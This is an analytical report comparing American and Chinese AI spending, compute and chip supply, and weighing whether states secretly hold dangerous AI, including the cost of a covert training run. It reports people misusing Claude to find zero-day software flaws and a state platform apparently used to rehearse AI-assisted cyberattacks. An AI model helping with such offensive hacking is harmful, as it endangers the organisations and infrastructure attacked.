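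Alibaba attributes the increase to more expensive chip components, the timing of purchases, new AI capacity and additional ordinary processors for AI agents, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Its compute has therefore probably grown by less than 60%.

In September Alibaba announced that it would expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. At Epoch AI's American price, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion, more than 13 times the three-year plan. Two months later Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that changes in countries' rules on computing, including new export controls, might lead the company to lower its long-term targets and investment plan. He still expected 2027 and the first half of 2028 to be its heaviest period of investment, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Because Alibaba might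 lower its targets, the 20 gigawatts are best read as an ambition.

Tencent's capex was 52.8 billion yuan in the June quarter, 176% more than a year earlier, and the search company Baidu's nearly tripled to 11.4 billion yuan. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is unlisted and does not publish accounts, but Bloomberg has reported that it plans to spend up to $70 billion in 2026. These figures appear in a study by the rating agency Moody's, summarised in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026).

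Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and about 132 billion in the second. A rough estimate for the full year is 460 billion yuan ($69 billion), assuming they match the second quarter in each of the next two. That is probably a little high, since Alibaba's capex fell by a quarter between the second and third quarters. Adding ByteDance's reported plan would double the total to about $139 billion, but half of that figure would rest on one unconfirmed report.

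### Why the published ratios differ

The investment manager Capital Group, the bank Goldman Sachs and Moody's have each compared the two countries' technology companies. Lee (2026) cites the first two firms' estimates in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Moody's comparison appears in *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026).

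| Estimate | Year covered | Chinese companies | American companies | American spending per Chinese dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Group | 2025 | $57 billion | $425 billion | $7.50 |
| Capital Group | 2026 | $118 billion | $791 billion | $6.70 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | Over $70 billion | About $350–470 billion (implied) | $5.00–6.70 |
| Moody's | 2026 | About $140 billion | Over $785 billion | About $5.60 |

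In late 2025, Goldman forecast Chinese spending of $70 billion, or 15–20% of American spending. The American range in the table is $70 billion divided by those percentages. Both sides have since raised their plans far above those amounts, so the percentage remains much more accurate than the dollar figures. Comparing Goldman's $70 billion with this year's $730 billion gives a ratio of more than 10 to 1, but this mixes forecasts made almost a year apart.

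Capital Group and Moody's nearly agree on spending by the American companies. Moody's total exceeds the forecasts of the big four because it counts six companies. The two differ by $22 billion on the Chinese companies, and a different figure for ByteDance could easily explain that. If ByteDance spent $49 billion instead of $70 billion, the estimate of $139 billion above would fall to Capital Group's $118 billion.

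Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a much larger ratio. It put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. These figures count money that investors put into AI companies, so they include almost none of the capital spending of Alibaba and Tencent, which pay for most of their data centres out of profits from shopping, games and advertising. The ratio describes the two countries' venture-capital markets fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much compute their companies can buy.

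Comparing research costs gives a smaller gap. Alibaba's division for AI models and apps had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter and lost 10.5 billion, which implies costs of about 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion). Alphabet's $7.7 billion research loss is about 3.5 times as large. The comparison is rough because Alibaba's figure includes the cost of running its Qwen app for the public, while Alphabet's mostly excludes such costs. The ratio would probably be higher than 3.5 if both figures covered the same kinds of costs.

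### Adding the Chinese state's money

One estimate suggests that the state pays for most Chinese AI infrastructure. Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that AI capital spending in China would reach 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) that year, including 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government and about $24 billion from the big internet companies, the South China Morning Post reported. People usually quote the top of the range, $98 billion, as the forecast.

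Later figures suggest that the companies' share is understated. Capital Group puts Chinese technology companies' capex in 2025 at $57 billion and Moody's puts it at $65 billion, both more than twice Bank of America's $24 billion. Some of the spending in the higher figures was not for AI, and the lists of companies may differ. If the higher figures are more accurate, government money was at most about half of the Chinese total.

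The 400 billion yuan also equals one year's share of the officials' 2-trillion-yuan forecast from January 2025. Bank of America may have reached the number independently, but if it used the official forecast, its estimate is not separate evidence of state spending, and adding it to the national network plan would count the same money twice.

Spending by state-owned telecoms operators is another source of double counting. Suppose China Mobile builds a data centre for 10 billion yuan and borrows 6 billion of that from a state bank. An analyst who overlooked the overlap could count the 10 billion as company capital spending, the 6 billion as state lending, and the same 10 billion again as part of the national network, for a total of 26 billion yuan.

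Only part of the operators' capex pays for computing. China Mobile planned to spend about 151 billion yuan in 2025, of which about 37 billion was for computing and most of the rest was for its mobile and broadband networks. Counting the whole sum as AI spending would overstate the company's AI spending at least fourfold.

The table below counts each source of state-backed money once, in billions of dollars a year. The lower column includes money for which there is reasonable evidence, and the upper column shows the amounts if China carries out the reported 2-trillion-yuan plan in full.

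| Chinese state-backed money | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds' investment in AI companies, all levels of government | 18 | 18 |
| Central government research grants | 5 | 5 |
| Newer national chip, AI and venture funds | – | 4 |
| Military purchases | 2 | 8 |
| State telecoms operators' computing, or the whole national network | 11 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 95 |

Several entries are rough. The $5 billion for research is a stand-in for Recorded Future's "several billion". The $11 billion is based on the assumption that the other two large operators together spend as much on computing as China Mobile planned to spend in 2025. The lower military figure is CSET's estimate from 2020, rounded up, and the upper figure is five times that estimate. The upper column includes the network plan instead of the operators' own computing because the operators would run most of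 the plan's data centres.

The next table compares these totals with company spending in 2026. The figure for the four American companies is $730 billion, the middle of the range.

| Comparison for 2026 | Lower estimate for China | Upper estimate for China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-backed money | $36 billion | $95 billion |
| Chinese technology companies' capex | $118 billion | $140 billion |
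| Chinese total | $154 billion | $235 billion |
| Four American companies' capex | $730 billion | $730 billion |
| American companies ÷ Chinese state | 20 | 8 |
| American companies ÷ Chinese total | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The four American companies spend about 8 to 20 times as much as the Chinese state, and 3 to 5 times as much as the Chinese state and technology companies combined. The Chinese totals overstate China's spending for two reasons. They still count some money twice, since a guidance fund's investment may later appear as a company's capex, and they use the same wide definition of AI as the $18 billion figure for guidance funds.

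The American side is incomplete too, because it leaves out companies such as Oracle and all federal money, including about $7.2 billion in AI contracts that the Brookings Institution had counted by March 2026. A comparison of whole countries would show a slightly wider gap.

But a state could pay for one frontier developer without matching the spending of four companies. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, which is close to the lower estimate of Chinese state-backed money and less than half of the upper one. China could probably afford a developer of that size if it redirected most of this money. It currently spreads the money so widely that the total is a poor guide to how much any one project receives.

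### What the money buys in China

Comparisons at market exchange rates may understate how much Chinese spending buys. Moody's finds that buildings, cooling systems and related equipment cost significantly less per megawatt in China than in the United States, and that land, labour and operation are cheaper too. Regional governments also offer companies land, green electricity, faster approvals and tax relief. This support lowers companies' costs but doesn't appear in their capex or in the state totals above.

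In Epoch AI's cost model, about $21 billion of the $38 billion for an American gigawatt pays for servers, and the other $17 billion pays for buildings, cooling, power equipment and networks. If everything except the servers cost half as much in China, a gigawatt there would cost $29.5 billion, 22% less. At those prices, $140 billion would buy 4.7 gigawatts instead of 3.7, and the American companies' lead over the Chinese ones would shrink from 5.2:1 to about 4:1.

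Higher chip prices can cancel this advantage. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that sellers in China were asking for about 50% more than the American price for racks of smuggled Nvidia B200 chips. Even with half-price construction, the saving disappears once servers cost about 40% more than in America. If all servers cost 50% more, a Chinese gigawatt would cost $40 billion, slightly more than an American one.

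Chinese companies don't buy all their chips from smugglers, so that example overstates their costs. But the domestic alternatives lag behind Nvidia's chips and software, according to Moody's. A company that needs more of them for the same work pays more for its compute, even if each chip is cheap. The advantage in construction and the disadvantage in chips probably largely offset each other.

China's cheap electricity saves little, and its lower wages matter mainly for research. If the $23 billion a year in guidance-fund investment and research grants bought twice as much in China as in America, the upper estimate of state money would rise from $95 billion to $118 billion. American companies would still be spending about six times as much.

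### The gap in gigawatts

Data-centre capacity offers a check that does not depend on exchange rates. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China, and expects 100 and 67 gigawatts by 2030. The gap would then grow from 24 to 33 gigawatts, while the ratio of American to Chinese capacity would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with a spending ratio of more than 5 to 1, partly because they cover all data centres, including those that store photographs or process bank payments, and both countries built many data centres before the AI boom. The figures also measure each country's accumulated capacity, whereas capex covers a single year, so a recent surge in American spending takes time to show up.

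China is expected to add 39 gigawatts over five years, an average of nearly 8 a year. At American prices, the technology companies' $140 billion would buy less than 4 gigawatts, and even in the cheap-construction example it would buy less than 5. State telecoms operators and other owners will presumably build some of the rest. Much of it may also hold ordinary servers, which cost far less per gigawatt than AI chips.

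The four companies' $730 billion, by contrast, would buy about 19 gigawatts a year at Epoch AI's price, twice the growth that the IEA expects in the United States. Some of that money goes to building in other countries and replacing old equipment, but the IEA's forecast may also be too low for the present rate of spending. If so, that is a reason to doubt that the ratio will narrow.

Older or less efficient chips do fewer calculations with the same electricity, so a Chinese data centre without the newest Nvidia chips would probably do less AI work than an American one with the same electrical capacity. Electrical capacity is good evidence that China can supply sites and power on a large scale, but it understates the American lead in compute.

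### Who owns the AI supercomputers

The best public evidence on compute itself is the survey of 500 AI supercomputers mentioned at the start, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025). It includes a system of AI chips on one site if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. The data come from company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models, and cover each system's chips, owner and location. The survey's comparisons of sectors and countries use 470 systems, including some that predate 2019.

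Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. If both had started level, six years of growth at those rates would have made the best company system about eight times as powerful as the best public one. In 2019 the most powerful system in the data was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth about $7 billion.

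In the same data, the United States has about 75% of the performance and China has 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. That is much closer to the ratio of company spending than to the ratio of data-centre capacity, which fits the explanation that much of China's capacity powers something other than AI chips. The data end in early 2025, before the recent jump in spending in both countries.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Their main concern is that public reporting is uneven, so coverage varies between companies, sectors and types of chip. Google, for example, uses many chips of its own design and publishes little about where they are. They still believe that the overall distribution is broadly representative, and say that any increase in secrecy among Chinese owners has not affected their coverage.

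It is hard to tell whether the uneven reporting makes the 80% figure too high or too low. The data cover about 15% of the AI chips that the largest companies hold but only about 10% of all AI chips produced, so they must cover other owners less well. Those owners include both governments and smaller companies. If the data cover governments less well than the average owner, the private share is somewhat lower than 80%. A system whose existence a government kept secret would not appear in the data.

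The survey classifies machines by owner, who may not be the user. A ministry can train a model in a data centre rented from a company, and the survey would record the machine as private. A government laboratory can also lend a company time on its supercomputer. The rise in the private share therefore shows that governments have lost their lead in owning the machines, but it doesn't show how much compute they can obtain from the companies that now own them.

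## The argument that states hold dangerous AI they have not disclosed

Published spending figures leave out anything a government has managed to hide, and some officials and analysts think governments may already have AI more dangerous than anything the public has seen. People who say this often mean different things, and some versions of the claim would require a state to spend and hide far more than others would.

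### Three claims that people run together

The boldest claim is that a state has run a covert frontier project and trained a model better than any released one. Evidence for this would mostly be physical, such as tens of thousands of AI chips with no known owner or a new power supply with no known customer. Other evidence could include prominent researchers leaving their jobs and no longer publishing, or a cyberattack beyond the ability of any known model, though investigators might not be able to tell such an attack from the work of a skilled human team. Accounting for nearly all the advanced chips in a country would be strong evidence against a covert frontier project there.

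A more modest claim is that a state uses models that companies have built but not released. Contracts, agency statements, and long delays between training and release would be evidence of this. At least one case is public. Since April 2026, Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to vetted organisations. The US National Security Agency tested it and was impressed, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, but lost access when new export restrictions led Anthropic to switch it off temporarily for everyone. The NSA's interest in Mythos is only slight evidence that the agency had nothing much better of its own, because it would probably test a leading model anyway.

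The third possibility is secret adaptation, in which a state makes an ordinary model dangerous with secret data, tools or staff. An intelligence service could train an open-weight model further on records of real computer break-ins, connect it to a store of unpublished software flaws, and have experienced hackers direct it. Leaked documents, captured tools and traces of AI in real attacks would be evidence of this.

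Some evidence that states hold undisclosed dangerous AI comes from leaked technical documents described in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The documents appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Its operators may also have used it to train AI to support such attacks, but the documents don't show how well any such AI worked.

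Martin also cites a Chinese-speaking group that used Anthropic's Claude to search for software flaws automatically. In a major security product, the group found several "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students can do this with a commercial model, an intelligence service with better data can presumably do more. Anthropic could watch the students because they were using its servers, but no company would see what a state did with an open-weight model on the state's own machines.

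### The premises

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. States have a motive to acquire dangerous AI capabilities.
2. At least one state has the means to acquire capabilities beyond those of released models.
3. That state could conceal them.
4. Released models therefore understate the most dangerous capabilities that exist.
5. Policy should therefore not treat public releases as the limit of what an adversary can do.

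Step 4 does not follow from the first three, which show only that a state could have such capabilities. The argument works if step 4 is weakened to the claim that released models *may* understate what exists. That is enough for step 5, since defenders have to prepare for attacks that are merely possible.

Step 4 can also be true for reasons unrelated to secret state programmes. When Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, the models on general release were less capable than the best that existed. But Anthropic had announced Mythos, and its existence was no reason to think any government was ahead of the companies.

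All three claims require that states have a motive, which is easy to grant. They differ in the means and concealment they require.

| Claim | Means the state needs | What it has to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Covert frontier project | Chips and power on a frontier scale, and a large research team | The data centre, the purchases and the staff, for as long as the project lasts |
| Private access | A contract, a legal order or a theft | Its use of the model, which the company will know about unless the state stole it |
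| Secret adaptation | A copy of a capable model, special data and a small team | The team and its results |

Analysts disagree about how much secret data helps. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, argue that governments could train models on data that companies lack, including military, police and criminal records and readings from many kinds of sensors. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that China's surveillance data gives it much advantage. Raw data is useful mainly for the first stage of training, for which American and Chinese developers use largely the same internet text. More of the recent progress has come from later stages, which need specialised data, and China's industry for producing such data is young.

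Both can be right, because they discuss different goals. Footage from street cameras would do little to improve a general-purpose model's reasoning. Records of thousands of successful break-ins, or a practice network that shows automatically whether an attack has worked, are much closer to the specialised data that Qian describes. Secret data therefore better supports the argument that states are secretly adapting models than the argument that they are running a covert frontier project.

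A lack of evidence never makes a covert state AI project more likely, but the concealment premise is easy to misuse because people can treat that lack as a sign of how well the state has hidden its work. How much the absence of evidence should lower an analyst's estimate depends on how hard the project would be to hide. Suppose an analyst begins with a 10% estimate that a state has a covert frontier project. If such a project would have a 90% chance of staying hidden, finding no sign of it should lower the estimate to about 9%. If it would have only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

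The lack of a wave of AI-driven attacks is also fairly weak evidence against states having such AI. Martin reports that by September 2026 cyberattacks had not risen in proportion to the record number of reported software flaws. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, has testified that attackers were "mostly experimenting" with AI. Both suggest that dangerous tools are not in wide use, but a state might keep a powerful one for a war or use it for quiet spying. Lily Ottinger of the newsletter ChinaTalk points out that China has long collected zero-day flaws and has often judged the risks of using them too high.

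### Who has made the argument

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models capable of devastating cyberattacks were only months away. Olivia Shen, director of strategic technologies at the United States Studies Centre in Australia, responded, "We can only see what's been released." She added that China, other states or companies could be developing models "just as advanced", according to *AI models that can take down governments and business months away*. The centre's summary shows she meant as advanced as Mythos or Fable, a version of Mythos for wider use.

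Shen said only that such models could be in development, and she thought they might equal the American ones, not surpass them. Her list also included companies. Her remark supports step 5 of the argument, but it is not evidence that any state has dangerous AI.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, went further in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," he said of China, and he called it arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best models. In the same article Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data it would need for a competitive frontier model. His objection would count against a covert frontier project, but much less against secret adaptation, which needs far fewer chips.

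American politicians who receive intelligence briefings have mostly described China as behind. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said that China was months or perhaps weeks away from matching American frontier capabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. This is some evidence against a secret Chinese lead. But intelligence agencies can be wrong, even about models that anyone can examine. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that China and Japan approached the American frontier with such models faster than the agencies expected.

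Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, drew a similar conclusion in the spring of 2026. She told lawmakers that several Chinese companies had stopped updating models they used to release openly, and that this might mean they were moving development behind closed doors. Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"* relays the account from Politico. A company may also stop updating an open model because it wants to charge for the next one or because the next one is late. Chinese developers had not stopped open releases altogether, since Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in June.

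The most detailed version of the argument is the "black box" scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In it, a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos, but "we will only ever hear rumors" of its power. Irene Zhang, who wrote the scenario, explains in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* how it could happen. The government learns that a leading developer has a model far better than earlier ones, takes it for its own use, and lets the company release only a weakened version. It also partly nationalises the company and pushes it towards government work, possibly including cyberattacks.

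One objection is that China would lose sales and influence abroad by locking up its best model. Zhang replies that China has many developers, so the state could take one company's model while the others kept competing. Her colleague Aqib Zakaria argues that China's regulators do not seem to test for hacking ability, so the company would have to convince them that its new model was different. The regulators would then have to reverse a policy of openness that Xi Jinping had just praised in public. Zhang doubts that they are so poorly informed, because they are probably in close contact with the developers. Three of her colleagues put the chance of the scenario at 15%.

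The black box is a forecast about private access, in which a company pays for and trains the model and the state then takes control of it. The scenario gives no reason to think that a ministry could train a frontier model itself. There are signs that Beijing wants the legal power to do something like this. Chinese officials have discussed export restrictions that would cover unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended the meetings, and details soon reached the press, which suggests that a seizure involving a large company would be hard to keep completely secret.

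Zhang also noticed a hint that the state already runs AI on secret material. In October 2025, China's internet regulator published a guide telling government agencies not to put state secrets into AI models that are not "secrets-informed", in her translation. This implies that some models are approved for secrets. Those may be ordinary models on closed networks, so the phrase is evidence that a condition for adapting AI in secret exists, but not that anyone has produced something dangerous.

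Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin reports that Chen wrote that some "countries and organizations possess the capability to rapidly and in large quantities discover vulnerabilities". Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Other officials in Beijing see Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and ask why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

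Chen was worried about models that their makers had announced, so he mostly feared private access to them. An American official could reasonably have the same fear about Zhipu or Alibaba. These fears make both governments more likely to seek dangerous capabilities, which supports the premise about motive, but they are not evidence that either government already has such capabilities.

Zelikow and colleagues want governments to build models designed to do harm, partly so that they can develop defences and learn what signs such work leaves. Knowing those signs could help intelligence agencies recognise a covert project elsewhere. But a government that acted on the argument about undisclosed capabilities in this way would create one itself, giving other governments more reason for their suspicions.

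### The argument in disputes over releasing models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but withheld the largest version. OpenAI's *Better language models* listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) reports an objection from Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher. She argued that the decision did not make sense because most academics could not afford the computing power to recreate the model, but any determined group with money could, including states that run propaganda campaigns.

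She was right that others could recreate it. When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it conceded in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had already done so.

But a group that recreates a model does not have to publish it. Some of the five also released their versions in stages. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* recounts that Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but kept it private after talking to OpenAI and others. Several groups had the model for some months before the public did.

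KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) distinguishes two effects of open release. Releasing a model would help states expand the propaganda they already produce, and it would let people who cannot pay thousands of writers run large campaigns for the first time. If states can build the model anyway, withholding it does little about the first effect but still limits the second. People who say withholding is pointless because states can build their own models assume that states are the only users who matter.

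An invented example shows how much the number of users can matter. Suppose five states have a dangerous model, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 5% a year. If a public release also gives the model to 1,000 criminal groups, each with a 0.1% chance a year, the total rises to about 65%, assuming all these chances are independent. A release can therefore add a lot of risk even when states already have the model and each state is ten times as likely as each group to cause a disaster.

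The example would overstate the risk if few of the groups could run the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has more than two trillion parameters. Zakaria estimates that running it takes about a dozen specialised chips and a couple of million dollars, which excludes most individuals but not a rich criminal organisation. Releasing a model also helps defenders, who can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

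If a hostile state may already have a powerful hacking model, there is good reason to give the people who protect hospitals and power grids early access to equivalent models. Without it, they would be at a disadvantage. One security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to understand how attacks are changing, and worries that restrictions will leave defenders less able to anticipate new ones. But the threat of such a state is a poor reason to publish a model's parameters, because attackers would get the same access.

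A similar argument appears in later disputes over open-weight models, but it usually concerns public rivals. CEPS (2026), a research institute in Brussels, argues that a company's restraint "only holds if no one else builds the same thing", and that it stops having any effect once open-weight models catch up. This had partly happened by June 2026. According to NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos*, security researchers found that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding software flaws, though it trailed American models in many other areas. A public rival weakens the case for withholding a model far more than a secret state model would, because anyone can download it. Even then, withholding the model gives software makers months to repair flaws before the rival appears.

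### The precedent from cryptography

The best historical evidence that states can be years ahead in secret comes from cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and anyone who intercepted it could read the messages. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that people could in principle exchange coded messages without first sharing a key, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found one in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another the following year.

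Cocks's method works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11. The receiver publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver, who knows the primes, can work out that the exponent 7 reverses the process, since 31⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31, and has to find the primes to read the message. Finding them is trivial for 33, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on ordinary computers for a well-chosen number hundreds of digits long.

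Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the method now known as RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's. GCHQ had been almost seven years ahead on the idea and about four on the method, but did not reveal this until 1997. It appears to have made little practical use of the discovery before academics caught up, so knowing about it first gave the agency little extra capability.

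The other famous case began at IBM, which in the mid-1970s designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Banks and the American government used DES for decades. The NSA advised on the design, and neither it nor IBM would explain how they had chosen the tables that scramble the data. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the outputs differ. In a weak cipher, some output differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use these patterns to work out parts of the key. The technique broke many ciphers easily, but DES was surprisingly resistant. The best attack of this kind on full DES needed about 140 trillion chosen messages.

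Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. His team had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it, then kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. The secret lasted 16 years. The outsiders were right that the NSA was hiding something about the tables, but the tables made the cipher stronger.

Outsiders did better when they reasoned from the cost of machines. DES used short keys, and in 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. They didn't know whether the NSA had such a machine, but they could show that it could afford one.

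### Why frontier AI is a harder secret to keep

The work at GCHQ took three people and almost no equipment, but a frontier model needs machines that cost billions of dollars. The precedent is therefore weak evidence about whether a state could hide a frontier project, since that depends mainly on chips and power.

Governments also employed many of the best cryptographers in the early 1970s, when few academics worked on codes. In AI, most leading researchers work for companies. Zelikow and colleagues, who include a former chief executive of Google, see no prospect that public institutions in the free world will match private companies' capital, workforce and knowledge. China's government might find it easier to order people to work for it, but it would recruit from a smaller pool. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese developers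 pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. A government that took many of the best researchers would set back the companies it depends on, and the researchers' colleagues would notice that they had left.

A mathematical discovery also costs nothing to keep. Cocks's method was as good in 1977 as in 1973, so GCHQ could stay ahead without spending anything until someone else found it. But a secret model falls behind as companies release better ones, so a state that wanted to keep its lead would have to buy more chips and train new models every year without anyone noticing.

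The precedent is more relevant to the other two claims. IBM's silence resembles private access, because a company made the discovery and a government agency helped keep it secret. Secret adaptation resembles the work at GCHQ, since a few skilled people with access to secret material could achieve a lot without large purchases. A small team might also find a much cheaper way to train models and keep it secret, but it would still need many chips to train a frontier model that way.

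## Whether a state could train a frontier model in secret

A government would need about 100,000 AI chips for five months to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025. Many governments could afford that, but getting the chips and running them for that long in secret would be harder.

### What one training run costs

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10^26 calculations, five times the 10^26 that the Argonne supercomputer could complete in about 15 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips in a large run are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for other chips. If 100,000 H100s achieve 40% of their top speed, they perform 4 × 10^19 calculations a second and finish the run in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

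Each chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the cluster draws about 130 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure for a similar cluster at about 150 megawatts. Electricity for the whole run would cost only about $30 million at the rate in Epoch AI's data-centre model.

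A set of 16 H100 chips cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). At that price, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. Buildings, cooling, power equipment and networks would add about $2.2 billion, based on Epoch AI's figures for American prices, for a total of about $5.3 billion.

A cluster of Chinese chips would cost more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. The data centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Scaled up to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, it would cost $7.9 billion and its computers would need 210 megawatts.

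Renting the chips would cost a state much less than buying them. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the run's 348 million chip-hours would cost $0.7 billion. But the cloud company would know that someone had rented 100,000 chips for five months.

At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training run took roughly 10–23% of research compute. At the same share, the whole project would occupy the cluster for between 21 months and four years, though a follower could skip some of the experiments. If a state kept the cluster for three years and employed 500 people at $1 million a year each, the programme would cost about $7 billion, or $2.3 billion a year.

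South Korea's growth fund plans to put nearly twice the $7 billion cost of such a training run into AI each year, and the lower estimate of Chinese state-backed AI funding is about 15 times that cost. India's and Britain's programmes would fall well short of it. The four big American companies spend $7 billion on capital expenditure every three or four days, so a state can spend far less than they do in total and still pay for a run of this size.

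### How much larger the runs of 2026 may be

No public estimate exists for the size of the largest training runs of 2026. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the largest runs grew at the same pace after September 2025, they were about three times as large by November 2026.

An estimate based on the biggest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is higher. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Horinger has just 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which must therefore equal nearly 1.2 million H100s. If all of Colossus 2 ran for 145 days at 40% of top speed, it would perform nearly 6 × 10^27 calculations, about 12 times the 2025 figure. SpaceX probably has other uses for the site, so 12 times looks more like a ceiling for one site than a best guess.

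A run three times as large would need 300,000 H100s, nearly 400 megawatts and about $16 billion. A run 12 times as large would need about 1.2 million chips and more than $60 billion. A government that secretly matched the largest run of 2025 might therefore still be behind the companies when it finished, unless it had found better methods.

### China's supply of AI chips

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents to add up their computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, as Epoch AI does. This measure somewhat overstates the performance of Chinese chips because it doesn't account for their weaker memory and software.

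Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, which Epoch AI says is roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies China's legal purchases and domestic production totaled about 1.2 million.

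Huawei made a large share of the 1.2 million chips. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites estimates of 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and a projected 805,000 in 2025. An Ascend has between a third and four-fifths of an H100's speed, depending on the version, so the table gives a wide range for domestic production. Legal imports are the remainder, and that row also includes chips from smaller Chinese makers.

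| Source of China's AI chips, through 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 | 0.4–1.05 million |
| Legal imports and other Chinese makers | 0.15–0.8 million |
| Smuggling | 0.29–1.6 million (median 0.66 million) |
| Total | 1.5–2.8 million (about 1.9 million at the smuggling median) |

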